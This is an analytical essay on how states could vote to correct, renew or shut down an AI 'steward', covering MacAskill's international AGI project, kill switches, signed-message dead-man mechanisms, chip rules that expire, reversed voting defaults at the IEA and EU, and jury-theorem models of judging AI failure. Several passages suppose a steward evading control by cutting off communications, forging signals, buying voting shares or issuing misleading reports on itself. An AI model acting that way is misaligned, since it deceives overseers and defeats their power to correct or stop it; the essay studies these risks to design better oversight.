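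Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, applies Intelsat's model to AGI. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, and members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside it. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill chose them because they already share intelligence or have essential parts of the chip industry. He leaves out Taiwan to make it easier for China to join later.

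Votes would follow equity, meaning ownership shares in the project:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale in stages to other countries and to companies | 23% |

Founders would invest in proportion to their equity. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so the American share would be $520 billion. The other founders would pay about $19 billion each on average.

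Countries in good standing are those that have agreed to stop training frontier models. Half of the 10 per cent set aside for them would be divided equally, and half by population. India would receive about 1 per cent of the project and Tuvalu about 0.03 per cent. Neither would get a board seat from these shares, because seats go to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment, and countries would receive these shares without investing. If the same split were used to allocate votes among all countries, India would have 9.2 per cent of the votes, China 8.8, the United States 2.4 and Tuvalu 0.26.

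Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could settle them alone, as it could in Intelsat. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). If countries bought all the shares for sale and every country's shares carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7 per cent of the votes to reach two-thirds. That is 31 per cent of other countries' votes, close to the 32 per cent it needed from its partners in 1964.

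The result depends heavily on who buys the rest of the equity, because companies can own equity but can't vote with it. It also depends on whether the gift shares carry votes. They may not, because the draft treaty attached to the note lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and countries merely in good standing are not members.

| Buyers of the 23% for sale | Do the gift shares vote? | American share of votes | Extra equity needed for two-thirds |
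|---|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of it | Yes | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| Countries buy all of it | No | 57.8% | 8.0 points |
| Half countries, half companies | Yes | 58.8% | 7.0 points |
| Companies buy all of it, or nobody has bought yet | Yes | 67.5% | None |
| Companies buy all of it, or nobody has bought yet | No | 77.6% | None |

The last two rows could describe the project's first years, since the shares go on sale in stages. The United States would start with more than two-thirds of the votes unless the charter counted unsold shares in the total.

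The draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could make even major decisions alone until other countries had bought enough shares. The rule in the main text also requires a minimum number of founders to agree, which would be the only restraint on the United States during that period. Under that rule, any four founders could stop a major decision, though together they might own only about 7.5 per cent of the project.

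The other 184 UN members would have little power to block. Even in the first row, where they hold 33 per cent of the votes, the nine founders have 67 per cent and can pass anything they agree on. China could buy all the shares for sale and still fall well short of a third of the votes. No coalition without the United States could pass any motion. The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes whether a country is in good standing. The founders could vote on that too, so a government that lost their favour might also lose its shares.

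### Shutdown and the kill switches

Both of MacAskill's lists of major decisions include the values and rules that the AI follows, so correcting a steward would need two-thirds of the votes and, in the main text, the support of six founders. Neither list includes shutting the AI down. If shutdown counted as an ordinary decision, the United States could dissolve the steward by itself, though it could not correct it alone, and it could stop all the other members from dissolving it. The lists do include decisions about when to deploy a model, and a lawyer might argue that withdrawing one is the same kind of decision. In that case, four founders could keep the steward running even if the United States and the other four wanted to shut it down.

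The kill switches in the data centres might make the vote irrelevant. MacAskill would place half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries, and give the leaders of every founding member access to the switches. He intends this as protection against the American government seizing the project after AGI arrives. The note does not specify whether each switch would work alone. If so, the prime minister of New Zealand could stop the steward without a vote.

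The founders would also hold separate parts of the encrypted model weights, the numbers that make up the trained AI, and decrypting them would take six of the nine founders. Four founders could therefore prevent the steward from starting again after a stop, but their refusal would not affect a copy that was already running. The table shows how often the founders would stop or hold back the steward under different requirements.

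| Founders needed to stop it | Coin tosses | Shared alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One of nine | 99.8% | 90% |
| Four of nine | 75% | 60% |
| Six of nine | 25% | 40% |

If any leader can switch the system off, a failed steward is very unlikely to survive, but it is very likely that one nervous or bribed government will stop a sound one. Under the voting rule, one government can instead protect a failed steward. Combining the two would not cancel these faults, because after a stop the American majority could vote to restart, another founder could stop the system again, and the outcome would depend on who physically controlled the machines.

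MacAskill suspects that the United States would not accept the switches. A milder version would give each founder its own share of the chips, which it could destroy if it thought that the others had broken the agreement. But if the United States owned half, the other eight could at most halve the steward's computing power.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes a shutdown arrangement that is less easily triggered. A group of countries would use cryptographic keys to send regular signed messages to the data centres, whose machines would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to halt the system.

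This counts silence as a vote to stop. A steward that cut off governments' communications to prevent a vote would shut itself down, whereas under most of the formulas considered so far it would benefit. However, a war or a damaged cable could also stop a steward that was behaving well, and the arrangement would fail if the steward could forge messages or alter the equipment that checks them.

### Feasibility as an argument for weights

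MacAskill lists his aims for the project in rough order of importance. It should be politically feasible, have a monopoly on developing AGI at least briefly so that it can slow down when it needs to, prevent any single country from ending up in control of superintelligence, benefit countries outside the project, and avoid permanent decisions where possible. The vote shares serve the first aim, political feasibility. The nine founding countries have roughly 9 per cent of the world's people, and MacAskill says that he is not happy about so small a group, which he calls "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

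MacAskill defends the shares by arguing that without a shared project, an American company or the American government would probably control AGI, because the United States leads in AI, and other countries would have no votes. If the United States would refuse anything less than a majority, a fairer formula would produce no project, and 48 per cent for everyone else is better than nothing. This is a good argument for joining, but whether it justifies 52 per cent depends on what the United States would really refuse. Its allies have more to bargain with than Europe had in 1964. The Dutch company ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC are currently irreplaceable in the chip supply chain, and MacAskill notes that other countries could, for example, threaten to withhold chips or close their markets to American AI.

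He admits that many of these threats look unlikely today. He thinks they would become more believable if governments knew that AGI was close, because a country left out might expect to lose all its power. But the same knowledge would make the United States value control more highly. The 1964 negotiations moved fast partly because Europe had nothing to threaten the United States with, and Forethought expects that stronger allies would get a better deal but take longer to negotiate it.

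Giving a leading state a large share of the votes can make the project feasible, but it does not ensure that the resulting body could remove a steward. The majority that makes the project acceptable to Washington also lets Washington protect the steward, and the kill switches that would prevent American control are the part Washington would be most likely to reject. If negotiators had to choose, reducing the American share only in votes on dissolution would do more to make an override possible than reducing it in every vote. The United States might find that easier to accept, since it would keep control of daily business.

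The draft treaty also sets a deadline for the renegotiation that Forethought wants. Permanent arrangements are due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the note. He now thinks it more likely that AI progress driven by software alone will be less explosive than he had thought, and that ordinary commercial pressure will solve the problem of making AI systems do what people want.

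### Votes for shareholders

Bostrom doubts that an Intelsat for AGI would be set up in time. It would need huge sums from governments, a treaty would be slow to negotiate, and existing AI companies would rather pursue their own projects than take contracts from an international body. It also wouldn't stop competitors by itself; the Soviet Union launched a rival to Intelsat in 1971, although it remained small. Intelsat's interim agreement took only two years, which is some evidence that negotiations need not be slow, but two years may be a long time in AI.

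He grants that other countries might find the intergovernmental version more legitimate than a foreign company, and might avoid American tax on their profits. His own proposal, open global investment, would instead keep AGI in one or several companies and encourage people and governments everywhere to buy shares. Governments would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. He argues that property law is older and better tested than any new institution, and that influential people who owned shares would resist a seizure.

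Under this model, votes would come with shares, and some shares could carry more votes than others. Bostrom sketches one class with one vote per share, another with 10 and a third with 1,000, which might go to founders. If a company issued 900,000 shares with one vote each, 99,000 with 10 and 1,000 with 1,000, holders of the last group would own 0.1 per cent of the company but have about 35 per cent of the votes, enough to block any motion that needed two-thirds. Bostrom would ideally like both profits and votes to be widely spread, and suggests a possible limit of 20 per cent on any one foreign country's holdings.

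Wealth would still decide who voted. Bostrom compares how ownership would be distributed using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings, against 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans. By his method, MacAskill's vote shares would have a coefficient of about 0.6 if people outside the founding countries held their 33 per cent evenly, and about 0.94 if only the founders voted. Open investment therefore looks more equal than a national project, but it could be much less equal than an intergovernmental one that gave other countries real votes. Bostrom also notes that the American fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies, so many small investors would not be voting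 for themselves.

Shareholders' votes differ from an override vote by states, because a government could vote only by buying shares, perhaps through a sovereign wealth fund, and a small rich state could outvote a populous poor one. The government of the country where the company was based could also forbid it to develop or sell a system, whatever the shareholders wanted. In a later exchange about the paper, he described this as a kind of double veto, because a project would need the support of both the company and its host government to go ahead. Since either could stop the steward, a failed one would be easier to remove than under MacAskill's voting rule. Other governments would have to rely on their own markets, any data centres in their territory, or remote switches.

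Another problem with both models is that investors share the profits, so those with the most votes would lose the most money if they dissolved a steward that was still profitable. A disaster would hurt them too, which gives them some reason to act, but a steward could fail people who own no shares for a long time before its investors felt any harm. A steward with access to money could also buy shares, and the votes attached to them, through intermediaries. Under open investment, only ownership limits and vigilant regulators would stop it. MacAskill's version is safer in this respect, since only countries vote and only 23 per cent of the equity is for sale.

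Critics have also objected that open investment would reward founders and early investors who, in their view, made AI more dangerous by racing to build it. He replied that governments could tax extremely large gains more heavily, so long as the rates stopped well short of confiscation. Such a tax would reduce the investors' wealth but not their votes. He offers the model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, after which he expects that governance may need fundamental changes. A shareholder vote on a steward therefore goes beyond his proposal.

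## Rules that hold unless enough voters object

Like Bostrom's signed messages, some treaties and proposals reverse the usual default, so a measure takes effect, or a permission runs out, unless enough voters step in. The same votes from the same members with the same weights can then produce the opposite result.

### Oil sharing without a vote

Sixteen industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in November 1974, after the oil crisis of 1973 and 1974. Its members promise to keep emergency reserves and, in a severe shortage, to cut their consumption and share the remaining oil. The treaty as amended in 2022, reproduced in Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, gives each of 30 countries three general votes and distributes another 100 votes according to oil consumption. Of the 190 votes in total, the United States has 45, Japan 17 and Germany 10.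 The nine smallest consumers, including Greece and Ireland, get no consumption votes and have only their 3 general votes each.

An ordinary decision needs 60 per cent of the combined votes (114) and half of the general votes cast. The special majority for most emergency decisions needs the same 114 combined votes plus 68 general votes, which requires the support of 23 of the 30 countries.

The measures don't need this majority to start. The Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, first finds that members have lost, or can expect to lose, at least 7 per cent of their oil supply. A committee of senior officials meets within 48 hours and reports within another 48. The Governing Board, where governments vote, then has 48 hours to meet and 48 more to decide. Unless a special majority votes to stop or change the measures, every member must cut its consumption by 7 per cent and join in sharing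 oil within 15 days. If the loss reaches 12 per cent, the cut rises to 10 per cent. When only one country is short of oil, it takes the votes of 27 of the 30 countries to stop the others from helping it.

Eight countries can therefore keep the measures in force against the other 22, even if they are among the smallest consumers and have only 24 of the 190 votes. The United States, Japan, Germany and Spain can also do this on their own, because the other countries have only 113 votes. If every country voted by tossing a coin, a special majority to stop the measures would form about once in 400 votes. The measures would start just as rarely if the treaty required that majority to start them.

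According to the IEA's official history, published in 1994, the founders made this choice because of the failure of 1973. A joint response then needed a unanimous political decision in the OECD, the wealthy countries' economic organisation, so a single opponent could block it. The founders wanted officials to start the system on technical grounds, with a strong majority of governments able to overrule them. They took the same approach to ending the measures, which stop once the Secretariat finds that the shortage has eased, unless a special majority votes to keep them.

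The trigger isn't fully automatic. In 1980 the agency's executive director, Ulf Lantzke, wrote to governments that the trigger was meant for export cuts, wars and major natural disasters, not for strikes, ordinary market swings or short-lived shortages. The Secretariat also has to estimate how much oil a disruption will remove, so it has some discretion to decide that a shortage falls below the threshold.

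The IEA appears never to have used the rule. It did not activate the sharing system during the oil disruption of 1979 to 1981. In the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991 it relied on a looser arrangement, which the Governing Board had created in 1984, under which members release reserves and cut demand together. Azernews' *IEA nations agree to release 400 million barrels of oil* counts six joint releases since the agency's founding, the latest in March 2026. By then, war in the Middle East had cut oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than 10 per cent of their earlier level. The strait had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil. Even so, the agency's 32 member governments met and agreed unanimously on the release, and the news reports mention no finding by the Secretariat. On 7 October, according to Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still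 to come* (2026), members backed a faster release of the remaining 100 million barrels.

Governments may prefer a flexible response, or the staff may be reluctant to impose compulsory cuts on the governments that employ them. Compulsory sharing could also have helped without ever taking effect, because a government that expects it has more reason to agree to milder measures. It is unclear from the record which of these matters most.

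### Fines that stand unless ministers reject them

In 2011 the EU changed how it votes on fines for euro countries, to make its limits on government borrowing harder to ignore. Until then, a fine needed the approval of a qualified majority of ministers in the Council, so a large enough minority could block it. Regulation 1173/2011 limits the Council's role and prescribes "reversed qualified majority voting" for decisions on sanctions. Under this rule, a fine recommended by the Commission stands unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects or changes it within ten days, so a large enough minority can keep it in place.

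The new rule nearly led to fines in July 2016. Finance ministers agreed on 12 July that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to bring their deficits below 3 per cent of GDP. EUbusiness' *Spain, Portugal face EU sanctions over excessive deficits* reported that the Commission then had 20 days to recommend fines, which should be 0.2 per cent of GDP, though both countries could ask for a reduction. On 27 July the Commission proposed no fine.

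Six commissioners wanted at least a token penalty, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes cancelling sanctions against Spain and Portugal*. Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission's president, suspended the meeting to talk to the leaders of both sides, and the lenient side won. Britain had voted to leave the EU a month earlier. "Sanctions, even symbolic ones, would not have been understood by the public," the economics commissioner, Pierre Moscovici, said in Dawn's *EU abandons budget fines against Spain, Portugal*. Ministers accepted the cancellation in August.

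Reversing the vote had moved the decision from the ministers to the Commission, which turned out to share their political worries. It also made leniency harder to overturn, because ministers who wanted a fine would have needed a qualified majority to change the recommendation. One case can't show whether the threat of fines led other governments to borrow less.

A charter could use the same device for a steward. If an independent monitoring body found that the steward had failed, the steward's role would end unless a special majority of states objected. But the body's staff would have to be willing to make that finding about a system running much of the world, and the records of the IEA and the EU are not encouraging. The IEA treaty has a second route that would be worth copying. Any member can ask the Secretariat for a finding, and if none comes within 72 hours, the member can take the matter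 to the Governing Board, which can start the measures by an ordinary majority.

Any such finding would also depend on honestly reported data. A recital of the EU regulation, quoted in a judgment of the EU Court of Justice, calls for fines on states that misrepresent their deficit and debt figures. But a fine would do little to deter a steward that compiled its own performance figures.

### Chip rules with an expiry date

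An expiry date takes effect even if no official is willing to act. In *Part III* of a series on hardware that enforces agreements, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose one for the rules that govern AI chips. Each chip would carry a security processor that blocked forbidden computations, such as training a very large model that had not passed safety checks. The processor would accept new rules only if the required states had digitally signed them. Each set of rules would expire after a limited time, perhaps three months, measured by a clock on the chip, and the chip would lock if no valid update had arrived by then.

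Aarne and Petrie compare two ways of deciding who must sign. In the first, a few major states or blocs must each approve every change. The rules then reflect real agreement, and no group can use them against a rival. But the government least worried about a risk decides how strict the rules can be, and a larger group of approvers is likely to include one that is even less worried. Smaller states would have little reason to join, though a bloc of them could share one signature.

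In the second design, states have weighted votes and a change needs k votes out of n. Some states could then write rules that slowed the chips a rival relied on, or threaten to do so to make it share its technology. A large state would therefore bargain for enough votes to block changes alone. Aarne and Petrie put this at n − k votes, but it takes one more. If a rule needs 67 of 100 votes, a state with 33 can't block it, because the others have exactly 67. They expect major states to insist on a veto, so they concentrate on the first design. They grant that a supermajority rule can restrain a state that becomes too powerful, and that states might accept one if none knew which state that would be.

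They worry that a state could secretly find a way around the chips' rules, then refuse to sign the repair and remain the only state free of those rules. Similarly, a government with hidden influence over the steward could veto every correction. If the steward's powers expired unless renewed, that government would need the others' votes to keep its advantage.

### One objection or twenty-three

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draft a treaty under which nobody would build a superintelligence, so there would be no steward to vote on. The draft is relevant because it sets different defaults for different decisions. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee a technical body that set limits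 on the computing power used to train AI. The Council would act by consensus, and if its members disagreed, nothing would change.

Any one Council member could veto the technical body's decisions, whereas overruling the IEA's staff takes 23 countries. In an emergency the body's Director-General could change certain limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. If an urgent change tightened a limit, either country could restore the looser one a month later by withholding its approval. Adding members would make a lapse more likely. If each member decided by coin toss, an urgent change would survive one time in four with two members and one time in 32 with five.

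Training runs of intermediate size would be blocked by default, and each would need written approval from inspectors of both countries, so one refusal would stop it. A veto reduces risk in cases like this, where the model goes untrained without approval, but it adds to the risk if it can block the renewal of an emergency limit that would otherwise expire.

The Director-General's job shows how the default can reverse the effect of a veto. The Council would appoint the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and could recall them early. If recall needs consensus, as other Council decisions do, either country could keep a bad Director-General in office until the end of the first term. Reappointment would also need consensus, so either country could deny a good one a second term.

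### A mandate that lasts and a mandate that lapses

A steward could hold its role until a vote removed it, or for a fixed term that lapsed unless a vote renewed it. The IEA's treaty works the first way after its initial ten years, continuing until an ordinary majority of the Governing Board ends it.

Suppose the 30 countries in that treaty used their combined votes to decide on a steward, with a threshold of 114 out of 190 and no separate count of countries. The United States, Japan, Germany and Spain, with 77 votes, could block any motion. If they opposed a motion to end the steward's role, the steward would stay even though the other 26 countries, with 113 votes, wanted it gone. If the steward instead needed a vote to renew its mandate, the same four could end its role by voting no, even though the other 26 wanted to keep it.

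| Combined votes of the countries that want the steward gone | Role lasts until a vote ends it | Role lapses unless a vote renews it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 76 | stays | stays |
| 77 to 113 | stays | goes |
| 114 to 190 | goes | goes |

The default decides the outcome only when neither side reaches the threshold, so a higher threshold widens the range of results it decides. At 60 per cent, that range is the middle fifth of possible results. At two-thirds it would be the middle third, and at the IMF's 85 per cent it would be everything between 15 and 85 per cent. At a simple majority, the default would matter only in a tie.

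The next table shows how changing the weights and changing the default each affect the chance that the steward is removed. The threshold is 60 per cent in every case, which is 18 of the 30 countries if votes are equal. The figures for the IEA's weights are approximate.

| Weights and model of voting | Role lasts until a vote ends it | Role lapses unless a vote renews it |
|---|---|---|
| IEA combined weights, coin tosses | 30% | 70% |
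| Equal votes, coin tosses | 18% | 82% |
| IEA combined weights, shared alarm | 41% | 59% |
| Equal votes, shared alarm | 42% | 58% |

Replacing the IEA's weights with equal votes moves the result by at most 12 points, while switching the default moves it by 16 to 64 points. Other weights could have a larger effect, especially if they gave one state a veto, and weights also determine which governments get their way. Still, negotiators could spend years on the weights when the choice of default might change the outcome more.

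The default also affects how many governments a failing steward would have to win over. If its role lasted until a vote ended it, the steward would need 77 votes to stay, which four governments could supply. If its mandate had to be renewed each term, it would need 114 votes every time, from at least nine governments.

A role that lapses unless renewed is also risky, because a sound steward would lose it if four governments refused renewal or, as with Bostrom's signed messages, if a war kept enough votes from arriving.

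### Hostages at renewal

Expiry dates give leverage to anyone whose consent is needed for renewal. Aarne and Petrie point out that if states failed to agree on the next rules, every chip would lock, so a state could demand large concessions for signing. They worry most about a state that had already found a way around the rules on its own chips, because it could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's chips while its own kept running. A steward would face a similar risk from a country with its own power system and advanced AI, which could let the mandate lapse with little harm to itself.

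A role that lasts until a vote ends it allows a similar threat. The blocking coalition could demand concessions from the other states in return for agreeing to remove a steward that was harming them, or from the steward in return for protecting it. If the role had to be renewed by vote, the coalition would instead have leverage over the states that depend on a sound steward.

Aarne and Petrie's main remedy is to let a smaller group of signatories, such as a majority, temporarily extend the existing rules when the full group can't agree on new ones. It is hard to decide how large that group should be. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly approve stricter rules, secretly sign an extension of the old ones, and keep using the old rules in some of its data centres. If nearly all had to sign, a few could again refuse to sign until their demands were met. With only three signatories,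 a majority is two, and those two could make demands of the third.

In the 30-country example, a full term could still need 114 votes, while a six-month extension on unchanged terms would need a bare majority of 96. The four countries with 77 votes could then deny the steward a full term but could not end its role, because refusing an extension would take 95 votes and therefore at least six countries. But if states could keep extending the mandate, it would in effect last until a majority refused, so the charter would have to limit the number of extensions.

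A charter would also have to prevent two versions of the mandate from being in force at once. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could report which rules they were running, and that each state's signing device could number everything it signed so that it could not approve conflicting updates. For a steward, a rule that any successful correction cancels every extension of the old terms might be enough, as long as the steward had no part in deciding whether a correction or an extension came first.

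Under their second remedy, a chip whose rules expired would fall back on a strict basic set instead of locking. These basic rules, which they compare to a bill of rights, would still allow small computations. They think this would be technically very difficult in early versions. The fallback would make an expired agreement less catastrophic, and it might also persuade states to accept weighted votes without a veto, since a state that disliked the new rules could return to the basic ones. Even then, they doubt major states would accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

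A steward whose mandate lapsed could similarly keep a short list of duties, such as running hospitals and the power grid, and lose all its other powers. Threatening not to renew would then give less leverage, because refusal would no longer put lives at immediate risk. The list would have to be exhaustive, and changing it would have to be at least as hard as renewing the mandate. Otherwise the steward's supporters could add duties until a lapse made no difference.

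Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the leverage. Some people might want AI development to proceed only with the consent of every major power, and a group that could refuse an extension might use that power to demand fairer sharing of benefits or more safety. They think this could work if the veto covered chips used for research, while chips that ran existing systems kept working under the basic rules. A charter could draw the same line for a steward, letting new powers lapse without broad agreement but continuing long-established services until a vote ended them.

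EU governments changed the default on Russia's frozen reserves with a smaller majority than renewal had required. A charter would have to prevent such a change. In the 30-country example, changing the rule on lapsing should take at least the 114 votes needed for renewal. If a bare majority of 96 were enough, a steward with that support could have the rule changed and would never need to seek renewal.

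## Voting on whether the AI has failed: knowledge, costs of error and influence

The formulas so far divide votes among states that want different things. When states vote on dissolving the steward, they must also decide whether it has in fact failed. That calls for a rule that often gives the right answer, and the fairest division of power may not give it. A steward with something to lose will also try to influence the answer.

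### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter independently picks the correct one with the same probability p. If p is above one half, a majority of three or more voters is right more often than any one of them, and its chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

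If three voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right in 21.6 per cent of cases and exactly two in 43.2 per cent, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 193 states that are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 99.8 per cent of the time. When each voter is right less than half the time, a majority does worse than a single voter. If each state were right only 45 per cent of the time, a majority of the 193 would be right about 8 per cent of the time.

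These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody knows how often governments would judge a steward correctly, but they show how a high threshold can keep a failed steward in place. Suppose the steward has failed and each of the 193 states has an independent 60 per cent chance of recognising it. A simple majority would almost always remove the steward, but a two-thirds majority like the General Assembly's, which requires 129 votes, would do so only about 3 per cent of the time.

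In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021) call results of this kind the technical core of epistemic arguments for democracy, which are arguments that many people voting together make good decisions. In a handbook chapter of the same title, they add that the main metaphysical assumption is that one of the two answers is objectively correct. That holds if the question is whether the steward falsified its reports or exceeded its powers, but it is doubtful if the question is whether the steward has been too generous to one region, because states may agree on every fact and still disagree. To benefit from the theorem, founders would need to define failure in terms that people can check.

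### Weighting votes by competence

If some voters are better judges than others, equal votes waste information. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, looked for the best rule for people who share a goal but differ in ability. The best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from treating each vote as evidence. A voter with accuracy p raises an alarm with probability p if the steward has failed and 1 − p if it is sound, so an alarm multiplies the odds of failure by p / (1 − p). A vote of confidence divides the odds by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which is what a weighted vote does. If failure and soundness were equally likely beforehand and the two errors are equally bad, the states should dissolve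 the steward whenever the alarms outweigh the votes of confidence.

Take three voters who are right 90, 60 and 60 per cent of the time. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The second and third have 0.81 between them, so the first always decides the outcome, and the vote is right 90 per cent of the time. With equal votes, the majority would be right only 79.2 per cent of the time. To outvote the first, the other two would each have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time. Six voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time could also outvote the first if they all agreed.

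Under the best rule, a voter who is right half the time has a weight of zero, and one who is wrong more often than right has a negative weight, so their ballot counts for the opposite side. Governments would not sign a charter that treated their votes this way.

### When one error costs more

Keeping a failed steward and removing a sound one have so far counted as equally bad. If keeping a failed steward is instead ten times as bad, the states should dissolve it whenever the odds of failure exceed 1 to 10. In logarithms, the net weight of the alarms then has to exceed only −2.30 rather than zero, because ln 10 is 2.30.

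| Who raises an alarm | Net weight | Chance that the steward has failed | Equal costs | Failure ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −3.01 | 5% | keep | keep |
| One 60% voter | −2.20 | 10% | keep | dissolve |
| Both 60% voters | −1.39 | 20% | keep | dissolve |
| The 90% voter | +1.39 | 80% | dissolve | dissolve |
| The 90% voter and one other | +2.20 | 90% | dissolve | dissolve |
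| All three | +3.01 | 95% | dissolve | dissolve |

A single vote that the steward has failed is now enough to dissolve it, even if the vote comes from one of the weaker judges and the other two voters disagree. The threshold has fallen from half of the weighted votes to about 12 per cent. A lone 60 per cent voter only narrowly meets it, because this requires a cost ratio above nine. If the ratio is above about twenty, the states should dissolve the steward even if all three voters call it sound, so there would be no point in holding the vote.

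A rule this sensitive keeps a failed steward only 1.6 per cent of the time, but it removes a sound one 68 per cent of the time, because a sound steward survives only if all three voters judge it correctly. Whether that is acceptable depends on the costs of error and on how likely failure was at the outset. If the founders expected only one steward in twenty to fail, that low probability would more than offset the tenfold cost of keeping a failed steward, and the 90 per cent voter would again decide alone.

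When many voters judge independently, the relative harm of the two possible errors has little effect on the best voting threshold. Suppose 193 states are each right 60 per cent of the time and the AI is initially as likely to have failed as not. If keeping a failed AI is ten times as harmful as removing a sound one, the best threshold falls only from 97 votes to 94. A two-thirds threshold would be justified only if removing a sound AI were more than 100 billion times as harmful as keeping a failed one. Supermajorities can still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as keeping reluctant states in the agreement, but anyone who defends one as protection against factual mistakes has to doubt that the states judge independently.

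### Voters who share a source

There is good reason to doubt that logarithmic weights suit a vote on whether the AI has failed. *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* lists the conditions under which these weights are best: known abilities, identical preferences, independent votes and two symmetrical alternatives. A vote on the AI might meet none of them. Independence is the least likely to hold, because the AI may be the main source of information about its own performance.

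Suppose that all states rely on the steward's reports, which are misleading 30 per cent of the time, and that each state is right 25 per cent of the time when the reports are misleading and 75 per cent of the time otherwise. Each state is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. But a majority of the 193 is now right only about 70 per cent of the time, because a misleading report deceives most of them at once. Adding another hundred states that rely on the same reports would not help.

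Choosing well-informed voters would not solve the founders' problem either. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in their handbook chapter that independence and competence are in tension. In this case, that is probably because states become competent by studying the evidence, most of which is common to all of them. Dietrich and Spiekermann reject the conclusion that huge groups are infallible, which they say rests on unjustified premises, but accept the more modest conclusion that larger groups are more reliable.

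A few states with their own instruments can provide more evidence than many states without them. If 190 states all follow the same reports, and those reports are right 70 per cent of the time, their votes together carry about as much evidence as one voter with a weight of 0.85. Three states that inspect the data centres independently, and are each right 60 per cent of the time, have a combined weight of 1.22. An override charter could therefore improve accuracy more by paying for separate inspections than by redistributing votes.

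However, separate inspections may all fail for the same reason. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) compares a superintelligence in government with institutions such as central banks. A central bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a legislature that can replace its leaders, so one weak check does not weaken the others. With a superintelligence, every check depends on the overseers' ability to evaluate something far more capable than they are, and if they can't, the checks fail together.

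### Why competence is a poor basis for votes

Nobody has a good way of rating governments as judges of a superintelligence. A rating needs a record of past judgements, and states might vote on dissolution only once. Mistakes in the rating can also make the vote much less accurate. If 193 states voted independently and each was right 60 per cent of the time, a simple majority would be right about 99.8 per cent of the time. Wrongly giving one state a decisive weight would reduce that to 60 per cent.

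Some research favours relying on experts over giving everyone an equal vote. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) reports that, on some assumptions about how expertise varies, following the best judge is far more likely to be optimal than following the majority, especially in large panels. But that rule works only if people know who the best judge is, and states would be choosing among candidates with a stake in the answer.

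A single accuracy figure also leaves out bias. A government that profits from the steward might raise an alarm about 30 per cent of failed stewards but only 1 per cent of sound ones. Its silence would then carry little information, but its alarm would multiply the odds of failure by 30, making it a stronger signal than an alarm from the 90 per cent voter. For a government hostile to every steward, a vote of confidence would be more informative than an alarm. An ordinary weighted vote cannot reflect these differences because a member's weight is the same whichever way it votes, but governments can still consider bias when they debate a motion.

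Even a reliable rating of competence would not settle who should vote. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring from someone's superior knowledge that they have a right to command. The political scientist Robert Dahl made a related case against guardianship, the idea that those who know best should rule. Weighting votes by competence would also have an absurd result here, because the steward would probably be the most competent judge of its own performance and so get the largest vote. If it were right 99.9 per cent of the time, its weight would be 6.91, enough to outvote seventeen states that were each right 60 per cent of the time. The reason to refuse it a vote is that its interests in the result differ from the states' interests, and this applies, less strongly, to any government that profits from the steward.

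An expert panel could instead publish its finding before the vote, and the states could then vote with weights based on something other than knowledge. The finding would influence the result only as far as governments found it convincing.

### Aid to members of the Security Council

Governments sometimes vote for reasons unrelated to the question being decided. The best-known evidence comes from the Security Council, whose ten elected members serve for two years and cannot stand again immediately. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, used this rotation to test whether powerful states pay for votes. Using data on American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001, they compared each country's aid during its time on the Council with its aid in other years, allowing for worldwide and regional trends.

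American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent while it was on the UN Security Council, although this estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, a fairly weak standard. The differences between years are more convincing. Kuziemko and Werker sorted years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. Council members received essentially no extra American aid in the quietest third of years, but nearly 170 per cent more in the busiest third. No country could have known years ahead that its term would fall in a crisis, so the difference is hard to explain by the kind of country that wins a seat.

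The timing also fits. Aid was at its usual level in the year before a country's election, rose in the election year, stayed high through the term and fell back afterwards. If membership had only drawn attention to a poor country's needs, aid would probably have stayed high for longer.

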